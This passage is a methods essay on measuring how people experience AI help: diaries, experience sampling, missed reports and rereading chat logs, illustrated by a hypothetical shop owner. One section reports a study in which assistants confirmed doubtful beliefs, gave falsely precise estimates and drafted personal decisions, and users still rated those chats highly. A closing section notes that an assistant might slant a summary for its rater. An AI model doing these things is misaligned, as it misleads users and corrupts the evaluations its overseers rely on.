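Lucas and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that people's expectations of how pleasant a situation is influence reconstructed ratings more than momentary ones. The results of a meta-analysis, *Just how miserable is work?* (Biskup, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019), are consistent with this. It combined 59 studies in which people reported their feelings both at work and away from it. In the studies that used real-time reports, positive feeling was 0.09 standard deviations higher at work (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.19). In the day reconstruction studies, it was 0.33 lower (−0.56 to −0.10). Real-time reports would therefore lead researchers to conclude that people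 feel about as good at work as elsewhere, and day reconstruction that they feel noticeably worse.

Biskup and colleagues suggest that people think about an event more abstractly once some time has passed, so the general idea that work is a grind influences their answers more the next day than in the moment. They acknowledge that they found no direct evidence that people hold such a negative idea of work. The two sets of studies also involved different people and jobs, and the difference between them was significant only after they excluded outliers. Real-time ratings of work aren't always favorable, either. In one study with about 1.5 million reports from 20,000 people, work ranked 38th of 39 activities for happiness, ahead only of being sick in bed.

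A day-old rating can still be affected by opinion. Someone who thinks AI assistants waste time may remember yesterday's session as more tedious than it was, and an enthusiast may forget the tedium. The childcare result suggests that recalling specific episodes reduces this influence, but recall probably doesn't remove it.

### Getting the times right

The formula for F needs the length of each episode, which people also don't remember very well. In *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, Cobb and Gross recently compared time-based sampling, event-based sampling and day reconstruction in a study of 17 people. Six noted their episodes when prompted by phone at a random moment in each 90-minute block. Five made a note after each episode, and the other six wrote their diaries the next day. Together they recorded 157 episodes.

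Episodes averaged 80 minutes in the prompted group, 97 in the event-based group and 110 in the reconstruction group. The shortest prompted episode lasted five minutes, while nobody in the reconstruction group recorded one shorter than 30. Cobb and Gross report a significant difference in length between the prompted and reconstruction groups (p = 0.029 for the overall test). The p-value is consistent with a test that treats all 157 episodes as independent, although they came from only 17 people, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. But they cite an earlier comparison that also found reconstructed times inaccurate.

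The study provides little evidence about feelings, because all three groups rated their episodes the next day. It also did not show that people find reconstruction easier. All six people in the prompted group and five of the six in the reconstruction group said they could imagine doing the study over several days. Some in the reconstruction group complained that writing all the notes at once took a long time.

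The missing short episodes are a serious problem for studying AI help, because a person would probably include a ten-minute conversation with an assistant in a longer episode called "paperwork" and rate that whole episode.

### Time stamps as cues

An interaction log records the exact times that people forget, and researchers have tried similar memory cues for years. *Footprint Tracker* (2012) describes a web tool that helped people rebuild their day from automatically logged images, locations, calls and text messages. *Beyond Experience Sampling* (2012) explains the reasoning behind such tools, that people who recall more of an event's context should recall their emotions more accurately.

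A small cue may be enough when the event is recent. In *Reconstruction and Reflection of Positive Experiences through Resurfacing Laughter-indexed Everyday Moments* (2026), people reviewed recorded moments from their own lives, and in 65 of 95 reviews they reported needing no extra context to reconstruct what had happened. They relied more on contextual cues for older moments. In *DiaryHelper* (2024), participants rated how much a tool helped them recall their diary entries in an interview, giving an average of 2.75 to a basic tool and 4.42 to one that recorded context automatically. These ratings measure how useful the cues felt, and a vivid cue could feel useful while leading someone to infer how they must have felt instead of remembering it.

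Cues can also lead people to an answer. Researchers had often linked *flow*, a state of deep and effortless absorption, to social media, but earlier studies tended to ask people directly whether they experienced it there, which encourages them to report it. *Flow on Social Media?* (Knierim, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by asking 40 students to reconstruct their absorbing activities without singling out social media. The students did this three times a day for five days, covering the previous evening, the morning and the afternoon. They could list up to six activities in each session, with start and end times. Meanwhile, an app logged their phone use.

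The students used social media for an average of 42 minutes a day, yet only 14 of their 673 reports of flow (2.1%) involved it. Without the log, the low share could have meant that the students rarely used social media. Combining the two records also showed that students reported less flow when they had used social media more than was usual for them, though this doesn't establish that social media caused the drop. The students may also have been embarrassed to report being absorbed in scrolling, or may have forgotten short bursts of it.

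Researchers studying AI help could borrow this separation and add the cues later. Participants would first write the diary unaided. The app would then show them only the times of yesterday's conversations with the assistant, and they could correct the length of an episode or split off a short one they had left out. They would report their feelings last. Researchers could keep both versions of the diary to see how much the cues had changed it. Showing the text of the conversations as well would be a different kind of check, with its own effects on the rating.

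Existing diaries of AI use collect similar data. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), people who used AI for emotional support spent two weeks answering 12 questions a few minutes to a few hours after a conversation. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), participants spent four days logging their prompt, satisfaction and emotional state each time they used an AI model. But both diaries cover only the time around the conversations. A reconstructed day also includes what people did with the advice afterwards and the hours when they did not use the assistant.

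### One day of Mara's bookkeeping

Suppose researchers had chosen in advance several days for Mara to reconstruct, and the program happened to crash on one of them. In her diary the next morning, she records four episodes involving bookkeeping and remembers the crash as taking an hour. The app then shows her the times of her conversation with the assistant about recovering her entries. She sent her first message at 2:02 p.m. and her last, confirming that the entries were back, at 2:19. She shortens the episode to 20 minutes and remembers that she spent the other 40 serving customers.

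| Episode | Length from memory | Length after seeing the times | Frustration (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 40 min | 40 min | 1 |
| Crash, and recovering entries with the assistant | 60 min | 20 min | 6 |
| Checking the recovered entries | 30 min | 30 min | 2 |
| Matching the till to the bank account | 30 min | 30 min | 1 |

Her duration-weighted frustration is 490 / 160, or about 3.1, with the remembered lengths and 250 / 120, or about 2.1, with the corrected ones. Her ratings of how she felt have not changed, and the peak-end value is 3.5 in both cases.

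The assistant was most useful in her most frustrating episode, so for each episode researchers would need to ask about its help separately from her frustration. Frustration can also come from the situation. In the 2004 survey, women who reported time pressure at work rated their enjoyment of work episodes at 2.88 on average, compared with 3.96 for those who did not. If the crash came on the day her taxes were due, the deadline would account for part of her frustration rating of 6.

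The diary would also contain a rough measure of time, which is what the assistant's forecast was about. Saving five hours a week means saving an hour on each of five working days, which might show up in a few days reconstructed before and after the change. The two hours she actually saved come to 24 minutes a day, which could easily be lost in the errors people make when estimating how long an episode lasted.

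### Choosing the days in advance

Day reconstruction reaches back only about a day, because it depends on specific memories. *Beyond Experience Sampling* describes an earlier tool, iScale, that had people graph how their opinion of a product had changed over time and recount the experiences behind each change. Mara could do this for all twelve weeks, but she would be relying on the same old memories she used for her remembered rating. A log might help her reach further back, since people make more use of cues when reviewing older moments, but that is not evidence that they remember their feelings accurately.

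Researchers therefore have to run the method on selected days before the rating is due. If they wait until week 12, they can reconstruct only the previous day. Kahneman and colleagues needed only one day per person because unusual days average out across 909 people, but Mara's crash day alone would misrepresent her twelve weeks. Six days, one per fortnight, would be better, and at 45 to 75 minutes each they would take her 4.5 to 7.5 hours in total. Researchers should draw the dates at random, because Mara might pick the days that stood out. To estimate the time saved, they would also need some days from before she installed the program.

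## Missed, late and influenced reports

A report made at the time is more reliable than a memory because the person doesn't have to reconstruct what happened. Researchers used to assume that people wrote these reports when they were supposed to. When some researchers checked, they found that patients had written most of the reports at other times.

### Late reports that look punctual

*Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people with chronic pain to record their pain three times a day, at set times, for 21 days. Some kept a paper diary in a binder with hidden sensors that logged when they opened it. Others used an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry.

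The paper group handed in cards for 90% of the scheduled times, allowing 15 minutes either way, but the sensors showed that they had used the diary at only 11% of those times. On 32% of the study days they never opened the binder, yet they returned cards for more than 90% of the entries due on those days. Allowing a 90-minute window raised the share recorded by the sensors to only 20%, according to the trade magazine PharmaVoice. The electronic group completed 94% of its entries on time.

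The electronic diary also had features to encourage punctuality, and some of the researchers worked for a company that supplied such diaries, so the 94% may overstate how well they work. The gap between 90% and 11% does not depend on the comparison with electronic diaries. Patients had filled in cards in batches, a habit known as *hoarding*. *Factors That Influence the Use of Electronic Diaries in Health Care* (Daniëls, Hochstenbach and colleagues, 2021) mentions patients completing paper diaries in the parking lot before an appointment. A card like that is a remembered rating with a false time on it, and it is more misleading than an ordinary remembered rating because nobody knows to discount it.

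A time stamp prevents people from giving a false time for an entry, but it doesn't make them punctual. *mHealth and wearable technology should replace motor diaries to track motor fluctuations* reports a trial in which 34 people with Parkinson's disease recorded their symptoms for every half-hour in an app that let them fill in earlier slots. The 18 most diligent patients made their entries about an hour late on average, and another 15 were more than four hours late. The researchers knew how late each entry was and could set aside the latest ones.

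Withdrawing questions after a set time prevents late answers. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used an app that sounded an alarm, repeated it after five and ten minutes, and withdrew the questions after fifteen. Participants still answered 93% of the prompts, but they were well paid and had only five prompts a day.

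With a heavier schedule, refusing late entries can leave large gaps in the record. Asai, Kawahara and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of motor fluctuations in Parkinson's disease*, had patients record their symptoms every half-hour from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., first for a week on paper and then for a week in an electronic diary that accepted only real-time entries. The 17 patients in the analysis made about as many entries each week (medians of 115 and 107). But the paper entries covered 69 hours and the electronic ones only 48, because on paper a patient could describe a whole afternoon at once. Asai and colleagues estimate that patients filled in about a quarter of the paper diary's time afterwards. In the electronic diary, 45% of the time was missing. Patients said they often didn't notice the vibrating alert or couldn't respond to it immediately.

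The electronic diary still agreed better than the paper diary with a standard quality-of-life questionnaire, on which a higher score means a worse quality of life. The share of time that patients recorded their symptoms as under control correlated with the questionnaire score at −0.58 in the electronic diary and 0.24 on paper. This is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and everyone did the paper week first.

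More worryingly, patients in the same study recorded on paper a median of 16 hours when their medication was not controlling their symptoms, but only 5 hours electronically. Those hours made up 25% of the recorded time on paper and 14% electronically. With so few patients, the difference could be chance, but it could also mean that people are least likely to answer when they feel worst.

### What unanswered prompts do to an average

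The size of the resulting error has a simple formula. Let xᵢ be how a person feels at prompt i, and pᵢ the chance that they answer it. The mean researchers want is the plain average over all N prompts:

T = (x₁ + … + x_N) / N

Over many prompts, the mean they get is close to

M = (p₁x₁ + … + p_N x_N) / (p₁ + … + p_N)

Write p̄ for the average chance of answering. The covariance of answering and feeling, Cov(p, x), is the average of the products pᵢxᵢ minus p̄ × T. It is positive if people answer more when they feel better. Dividing the top and bottom of M by N turns the top into p̄ × T + Cov(p, x) and the bottom into p̄, so

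M − T = Cov(p, x) / p̄

Suppose an app asks Mara at twelve moments in a week how well her work is going, from 0 to 10. Eight of the moments are calm. She would rate these 6, and she answers 90% of such prompts. At the other four, the program is malfunctioning and customers are waiting. She would rate these 2, but she answers only 30% of such prompts.

Her true mean is (8 × 6 + 4 × 2) / 12, or 4.67. On average she would answer 7.2 times in the calm moments and 1.2 times in the bad ones, so the recorded mean over many such weeks would be (7.2 × 6 + 1.2 × 2) / 8.4, or 5.43, which is 0.76 too high. The formula gives the same error, because the covariance (0.533) divided by the average chance of answering (0.7) is 0.76.

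If Mara had answered 70% of the prompts in both kinds of moment, the covariance and the error would both be zero. Researchers would see the same overall response rate of 70% whether or not her rate differed between the two kinds. They can work out how wrong the recorded mean could be, because the true mean is 0.7 × 5.43 plus 0.3 times the average of the ratings she never gave. The true mean would be 3.8 if those ratings were all 0 and 6.8 if they were all 10, a range too wide to be much help in deciding whether Mara had a good week.

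Researchers can see when people miss a survey, but not how they felt at the time. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* reports on 626 people in four European countries who received an average of 11.5 surveys a day for nine days and answered 63.4% of them. They were less likely to answer in the afternoon and evening than in the morning, and the odds of an answer were 23% lower at weekends. With that drop in odds, someone who answered 65% of weekday surveys would answer about 59% of weekend ones.

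Giving each weekend answer more weight would correct for that. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also recommends including the day of the study in the analysis, since people may miss more prompts as a study goes on. Neither adjustment works when people miss a prompt because of the feeling it asks about.

Average response rates are around or slightly below the 80% that researchers often treat as adequate. *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research* cites a meta-analysis of 477 articles by Wrzus and Neubauer that found an average of 79%. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology* found an average of 74.4%, with higher rates where payment depended on answering. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research*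 reviewed 48 studies of adolescents and young adults, in which people completed 91% of once-a-day diaries but 77% of surveys that came several times a day.

Published averages are probably too high, because in 13 of those 48 studies the researchers dropped some participants from the analysis, often for answering too little. This excluded the people who found the prompts hardest to answer.

Mara's twelve weeks would be unusually long for this kind of study. Howard and Lamb (2023), in *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, sent 182 surveys to 196 students over 14 weeks, and the response rate fell gradually from 88.9% to 70%. If a study of AI help prompts people only when they use the assistant, it also loses reports from anyone who gives up on the assistant, and those people are probably less satisfied than the ones who stay.

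### When asking changes the answer

Even if Mara answers every question on time, her answers may not describe the weeks she would have had without the questions. Measuring an experience or behaviour can change it, an effect called *reactivity*. For example, someone who knows that an app will soon ask about frustration may start to watch for it.

Toledo and colleagues cite a study of women at raised risk of heart disease who took about 796 more steps on the first day of a ten-day protocol than later. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* found that people became clearer about their own emotions over the course of a study. More prompts a day could be expected to produce a bigger change, because people would monitor themselves more, but the change did not depend on the number of prompts. Either a few prompts are enough or something else about taking part was responsible.

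Repeated questions can also change how people report an experience without changing the experience. Telling a change in reporting from a change in experience takes a second measurement that does not rely on what people say, which is rarely available for feelings. Toledo and colleagues had one because they studied physical activity. Their 315 American participants wore a motion sensor on the thigh for a week and answered questions about how many minutes they had been sitting or moving. The researchers randomly assigned people to report on either the past two hours or the past five minutes.

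In the two-hour group, reports drifted away from the sensor measurements. Relative to measured sitting time, reported sitting time rose by 1.4 minutes per hour with each day of the study. Reported activity at first fell relative to measured activity and then recovered. Based on the published coefficients, the drop was about 3 minutes per hour on day four and a little over 1 minute on day seven. Toledo and colleagues found no such drift in the five-minute group, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. This is a reason to ask people how they feel now instead of how they have felt since the last prompt.

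In four studies that Stone and colleagues describe, people reported more negative feelings at the start than later, for no apparent reason, with small to medium effects. Not every study finds this *initial elevation*, but it could make an assistant seem more helpful than it is. If Mara's prompts had started on the day she installed the program, her reported frustration might have fallen over the first fortnight because she was getting used to the questions, and the drop would have been wrongly attributed to the program. Starting the prompts a few days before installation would reduce this problem.

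Fatigue can make people answer carelessly even when they keep responding, so a good response rate doesn't guarantee that they are still reading the questions. Stone and colleagues plotted answering times for 706 adults who received up to 42 prompts in a week, and found that the times fell by 32%. Some of that is practice, but in another week-long study the share of answers too fast to have been thought through rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. Toledo and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 454 people in nine clinical studies, in which careless answers increased while the response rate held steady at about 80%. Interviews after a study lasting many months suggest that tired participants drift towards neutral answers, which would understate the peaks that make an experience memorable. Stone and colleagues suggest adding questions that check whether people are paying attention.

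All this takes time and money. Five prompts a day for twelve weeks would be 420 prompts. At one minute each, Mara would need seven hours to answer them, about as long as the upper estimate for reconstructing six separate days. Studies in *Applications of the experience sampling method (ESM) in paediatric healthcare* that paid by the answer added between $0.25 and $2.50 for each one, so her 420 answers would cost between $105 and $1,050. Toledo and colleagues paid up to $200 for a single week, which also included wearing the sensor.

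Payment improves response rates overall, but surprise bonuses made no difference in Howard and Lamb's study, and students answered fewer surveys in the week after they won a gift card. Paying per answer also rewards careless answers as much as careful ones.

### When the assistant has already shaped the report

Even if Mara answered every prompt within a minute and thought carefully each time, her reports could be wrong about the help, because the assistant influenced the opinions she reported. A conversation can leave someone with a false belief and a good mood, and a report made right then will record the good mood.

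Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. There are three types:

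- *Reality distortion*: the assistant confirms a doubtful belief or states a guess as fact.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, or whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over a personal decision or action, such as writing a message to an ex-partner, and carries out what the assistant produces.

The main sample was about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation's potential for each type of harm on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". If the potential was moderate or severe, it checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as an expression of regret or an action based on a false belief. Models then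 described the conversations, grouped similar ones and summarised each group, so the researchers could study the patterns without reading private chats.

On a test set of 50 conversations, Opus gave the same rating as a human labeller 74% of the time and was within one step 96% of the time. In a separate test, Haiku's screening missed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe.

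Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs up in each category with the share across all rated conversations.

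| Type | Thumbs up where there was moderate or severe potential | Thumbs up where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement distortion | Above average | Below average |
| Action distortion | Above average | Below average |

The middle column shows that people liked these conversations more than usual, which is a warning for anyone who relies on ratings made at the time. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so generous ratings of relationship advice alone don't explain it.

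The last column depends on what users had found out. In the typical case of action distortion, someone sent a message that Claude had drafted, it went badly, and they returned to the same conversation to complain. Their comments included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A thumbs down given at that point is a rating made after a short delay, when the user had seen the first consequences. People who had adopted a false belief and acted on it mostly went on believing it, so they had no reason to lower their rating.

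The low ratings are also partly a product of the method. Opus treated regret as one sign that harm had happened, and a person who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up. Someone who regretted a message but never reopened the chat would not appear in the last column. The figure for value judgements is the least reliable because the researchers found no confirmed example on which to test that part of the detector.

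The higher ratings in the middle column could also be deserved. "Potential" doesn't mean that harm occurred, and many people who asked for a finished message may have been glad to get one and right to send it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Users who click a thumb may also differ from those who don't, and Anthropic expects users to click more often when a conversation was notably good or bad. The study therefore shows that approval and the risk of being misled can occur together, but not how often approval was a mistake.

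Mara's conversation was about bookkeeping, where such problems are uncommon, but her assistant's 80% estimate resembles one of them. After flattery and agreement, the most common route to reality distortion was *false precision*, an exact-sounding answer to something nobody could know. The instructions to Opus include "80 percent chance" as an example of wording that may signal too much confidence. The assistant may have had good grounds for its 80%, and Mara's mood reports could not show whether it did. If it had talked her into the figure, she would still have sincerely reported 80% when prompted that same evening. To detect the influence, researchers would have had to ask for her own estimate before she opened the chat.

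## Showing raters the verbatim conversation

The chat software saves each message as Mara or the assistant sends it, so an interaction log doesn't depend on her noticing a prompt or answering it carefully. In week 12 she can open the conversation and read the sentence that contained the 80%. If she then rates the help, she gives a *record-informed rating*.

Suppose the conversation had 18 messages over 25 minutes. Mara began by asking whether software would be quicker than her paper ledger, and mentioned that her accounts took about ten hours a week. The assistant suggested a particular program. She wrote that she wasn't sure it was worth the trouble, and the assistant replied that she had an 80% chance of saving at least five hours a week by week 12. Two minutes later she wrote that she would try it.

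### What the log can and can't settle

If Mara remembers a promise of five hours, she can see from the log that the assistant gave a probability instead. She can also see that using software was her idea and that the assistant chose the program. The estimate came right after she expressed doubt, which a reviewer might reasonably hold against the assistant, and she decided within two minutes of getting the estimate.

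The log is missing other information too. She didn't mention her own 40% in the conversation. She may have skimmed the reply for the number, or phoned her accountant that evening before paying for the program. She may have spent some of the ten hours chasing late payers, which no bookkeeping program would shorten, but the log shows only that she typed "ten". It also doesn't show where the 80% came from.

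A log of a spoken conversation leaves out even more. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, looked for signs of emotion in everyday voice conversations by running classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on the transcripts. A transcript doesn't record tone of voice, so a sarcastic "great" looks the same as a sincere one.

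### Who had the idea?

People are bad at remembering who proposed what, even after only a week. Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 people to come up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each idea. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, participants could only paste and trim text from a chatbot. For the rest, they had no chatbot. Each person ended up with 40 sentences, covering the four combinations of who came up with the idea and who wrote the sentence.

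About a week later, participants saw those 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the wording had come from them or from the chatbot. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the second session would test their memory, so few could have prepared.

| Idea came from | Sentence came from | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
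|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

People who had written up a chatbot's idea in their own words did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because they usually claimed the idea as theirs. Confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy for these items. If anything, people were slightly more confident when they were wrong (a correlation of −0.09).

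Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model that separates remembering from guessing. For a sentence that someone recognises, it works roughly like this:

P(correct) = s + (1 − s) × g

Here s is the chance that a person remembers the source, and g is the chance that a guess is right. The estimate of s was 0.39 for ideas and 0.62 for sentences. People who had forgotten where an idea came from guessed "chatbot" 43% of the time, so for a chatbot's idea the model gives 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43, or about 65% correct. For their own ideas it gives about 74%. These figures average over the combinations, so they don't show how badly people did on the chatbot ideas they had written up themselves.

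That combination is the closest to Mara's case. The assistant picked the program, and she then spent twelve weeks setting it up and using it. She may well remember the choice as her own, and if so, her rating would leave out the most important thing the assistant did. The experiment probably exaggerates this risk in one way, because 40 small tasks in one sitting are easier to mix up than a single decision about one's own shop. But people in the experiment had only a week to forget, which could make it understate the risk.

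Participants made these mistakes even though they could see the sentence. More than half said they had looked for clues in the writing style, such as tone or grammar. Rereading a sentence was therefore not enough for them to remember its source, so a rating screen has to label who wrote each message.

Questions about who proposed what also come up more often than they used to. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 825,000 turns (a message and its reply) from the ChatGPT histories of 300 people. ChatGPT suggested where to go next in about 43% of turns, and users followed it in 18%. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one such suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. The exact figures are uncertain because another AI model labelled the turns, but the increase is large.

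### Stated use and logged use

Anyone who rates several months of help also has to remember how much they used the assistant and for what. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons of reported and logged digital media use from 44 studies, mostly of phones and social media. The average correlation was 0.38, so logged use accounts for only about 14% of the variation in what people report.

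Group averages were not much more accurate. The average report came within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so no fixed correction would work here either. Parry and colleagues point out that people find it especially hard to recall things they do often and in the middle of other activities. Many people use AI assistants in this way.

The log can be the faulty measure, though. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes an early study of 49 students who said they spent 145 minutes a day on Facebook, while software on their computers recorded 26. The software didn't track their phones or tablets.

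Asking sooner may make people's reports more accurate. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* reports that an app on the phones of 495 adolescents recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. Their reports about the past year averaged 1.44 hours, while those they gave just after the tracking period averaged 1.63. The close averages don't show that individual adolescents were accurate, and the reports about the past year covered a different period.

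There is less research on AI use, but it has had similar results. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Emily McKinley and colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 other adults. Visits to AI sites made up about 1% of the students' browsing and 0.44% of the other adults'. The adults' estimates of how often they used AI correlated only moderately with their histories. The shares are from 2025 or earlier and are probably higher now. They are also based on page visits, so a long conversation in one tab might count once.

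Voncken's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, compared the survey answers of 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. The amount of use was roughly similar in the two sources, although the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week. The prompts differed more. The share of people whose typical prompt was a short paragraph was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the logs, and the share whose typical prompt was one line was 42 points lower. The median number of task types was four in the logs and two in the survey.

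These findings are only tentative, because they come from so few people and no one's answers were linked to their own log. They suggest that people remember roughly how much they used an assistant but forget the short follow-up questions. In Mara's case, a follow-up such as "are you sure?" could be the most important thing she typed.

People's descriptions of their purpose can also leave out much of what they do. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using it. Of the 237 people who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. The paper also reports 47.8% for those who had not named companionship as their main reason, which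 is hard to reconcile with 92.9% overall, but both figures are far above 11.8%. The users weren't necessarily wrong, because they could have had other reasons besides their main one.

Rare events may be the easiest to forget. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who take part in paid online studies on the platform Prolific, and 11.3% said they had used AI to help with a study at least once. The researchers then checked the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68.4% had used it to help with a study. About 63% of the surveyed workers were also weekly users. If those users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the survey group should have said yes.

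Embarrassment is one explanation, but a second version of the question, which hid each person's answer from the researchers, raised the figure only to 14.2%. Few of the 408 had used ChatGPT on even 2% of their submissions, so many people may have forgotten. The 68.4% could also be too high, because the workers had made about 1,750 submissions each on average, and one false positive from the model that checked them was enough to put someone in the "ever used" group.

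### Designing the rating screen

A rating screen could first ask Mara to rate the help from memory and to recall what the assistant recommended, how sure it was, and who first suggested using software. It would lock those answers and show her the conversation. She would then rate the help again and write a sentence about anything that had changed her mind.

Suppose she first gives 2 out of 5 because she remembers a promise of five hours, then reads the 80% and raises her rating to 3. Researchers should keep both ratings. The 2 is a better guide to whether she will use the assistant again, since it reflects what she remembered before seeing the log, while the 3 is better evidence about the advice. Her wrong answer about the assistant's confidence helps explain the difference.

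She might have changed her rating anyway, just because someone asked her to think again. She might also have moved further if she hadn't already committed herself to a 2. Researchers can measure both effects by randomly dividing raters into three groups. The numbers here are invented:

| Group | First rating | What happens next | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate, read, rate | 3.0 | Reads the log | 3.5 |
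| Rate, pause, rate | 3.0 | Thinks it over without the log | 3.1 |
| Read, rate | None | Reads the log | 3.7 |

The log raised ratings by (3.5 − 3.0) − (3.1 − 3.0), or 0.4 points. Raters who had not given an earlier rating ended up 0.2 points higher than those who had, so rating first lowered the later rating slightly. That seems acceptable if researchers want to study memory, because they get a remembered rating from everyone in the first group. If they only want the best judgement of the advice, they should show the log first.

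Showing the full text of the log is best for a conversation like Mara's. If its 18 messages contain 2,500 words, she can read them in ten minutes at 250 words a minute. The conversations Karnam and colleagues collected averaged six turns, so most raters could read theirs in full.

An agent that works alone for hours can leave a log of commands, file changes and notes that runs to 100,000 words, which would take nearly seven hours to read. A rater given that much text may ask a chatbot to do the rating. In the Prolific data, longer tasks were more likely to involve help from ChatGPT, and about half of the submissions that involved such help had a bounded answer, such as a choice or a rating.

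Raters of long logs therefore need excerpts, and whoever chooses them can bias the rating. Mara would pick the passages she remembers, so the excerpts would tend to confirm her memory. The company that makes the assistant would like a good rating, so it might choose flattering passages. A researcher who knows that the program saved only two hours may include the 80% but leave out a warning three messages later.

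A better approach would be to write a selection rule before anyone knows the outcome and have a program apply it. The rule might select every message in which the assistant recommends something, gives a number or warns about a risk, along with the messages just before and after it. Raters would see the excerpts in their original order, with names, times and a link to the full text. In Mara's conversation, the rule would select the 80% and the doubt she expressed just before it, without which the 80% would look like an ordinary answer to a question.

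A summary is quicker to read than excerpts but harder to trust. Zindulka and colleagues mixed in new sentences about problems that participants had already worked on. Participants wrongly claimed to remember about 39% of these sentences, even though each contained a proper name that should have made it easier to reject. Mara might likewise accept a summary that mentions a warning the assistant never gave. The assistant being rated certainly shouldn't write the summary, because it could tailor it to the rater.

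### Rereading once the outcome is known

Researchers who study teaching and medicine have long used a similar method called *stimulated recall*, in which people watch a video of themselves at work and describe what they were thinking. The video reliably shows what they said and did, but they describe their thoughts afterward, when they already know how the lesson or consultation ended.

Mara has the same problem when she rereads the chat. She knows that the program saves her two hours a week, so "80%" now looks overconfident. If it had saved her six, the same estimate would look like good judgement. Her own message, "I'm not sure it's worth the trouble", may look to her like proof that she saw the failure coming, although someone who thought the chance was 70% could have written it too. The log might strengthen her hindsight bias, because she would feel that she had written evidence for her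 view.

The comparison of three groups wouldn't reveal this, since everyone in it knows the outcome. Researchers could instead give Mara's conversation to strangers, telling one group that the program saved two hours a week, another that it saved six, and a third nothing about the outcome. They would ask everyone whether it was reasonable to write 80%, given what Mara had told the assistant. The outcome shouldn't change the answer, so any difference between the groups would measure how much knowing it affects how people read the conversation.

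Readers who don't know the outcome aren't ideal judges either, because they have to rely on what the assistant wrote, which can mislead them as it misled the customers in the online shop experiment. Researchers could help by giving these readers independent facts, such as how much time other shops had saved with the same program. The readers could then judge fairly whether the advice was sound when the assistant gave it, though only Mara can judge whether it worked out for her.

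Hindsight has much less effect on answers to factual questions, such as whether the assistant gave a probability, because later events don't change what the assistant said. This is a good reason to ask such questions separately and not just collect a single score.

### What happens outside the log

A log covers one tool, but people often take advice from several. Of the 408 workers in the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% said they used at least one other AI service more than once a month, and the researchers had no histories from those services. Mara might have asked a second chatbot the same question and followed its answer. Reading the first chatbot's log would then lead her to credit or blame the wrong assistant.

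Recording what people do online would help but would still leave gaps. McKinley and colleagues had only Chrome histories, without phone apps or the content of any chat. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* used software that participants installed on their personal devices, so it might have missed browsing on work computers and would have missed anything outside a web browser. Pew acknowledges these limits. A simpler way to fill the gaps is to ask raters, on the day of the conversation, where else they had looked for advice.

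### Who agrees to share a log

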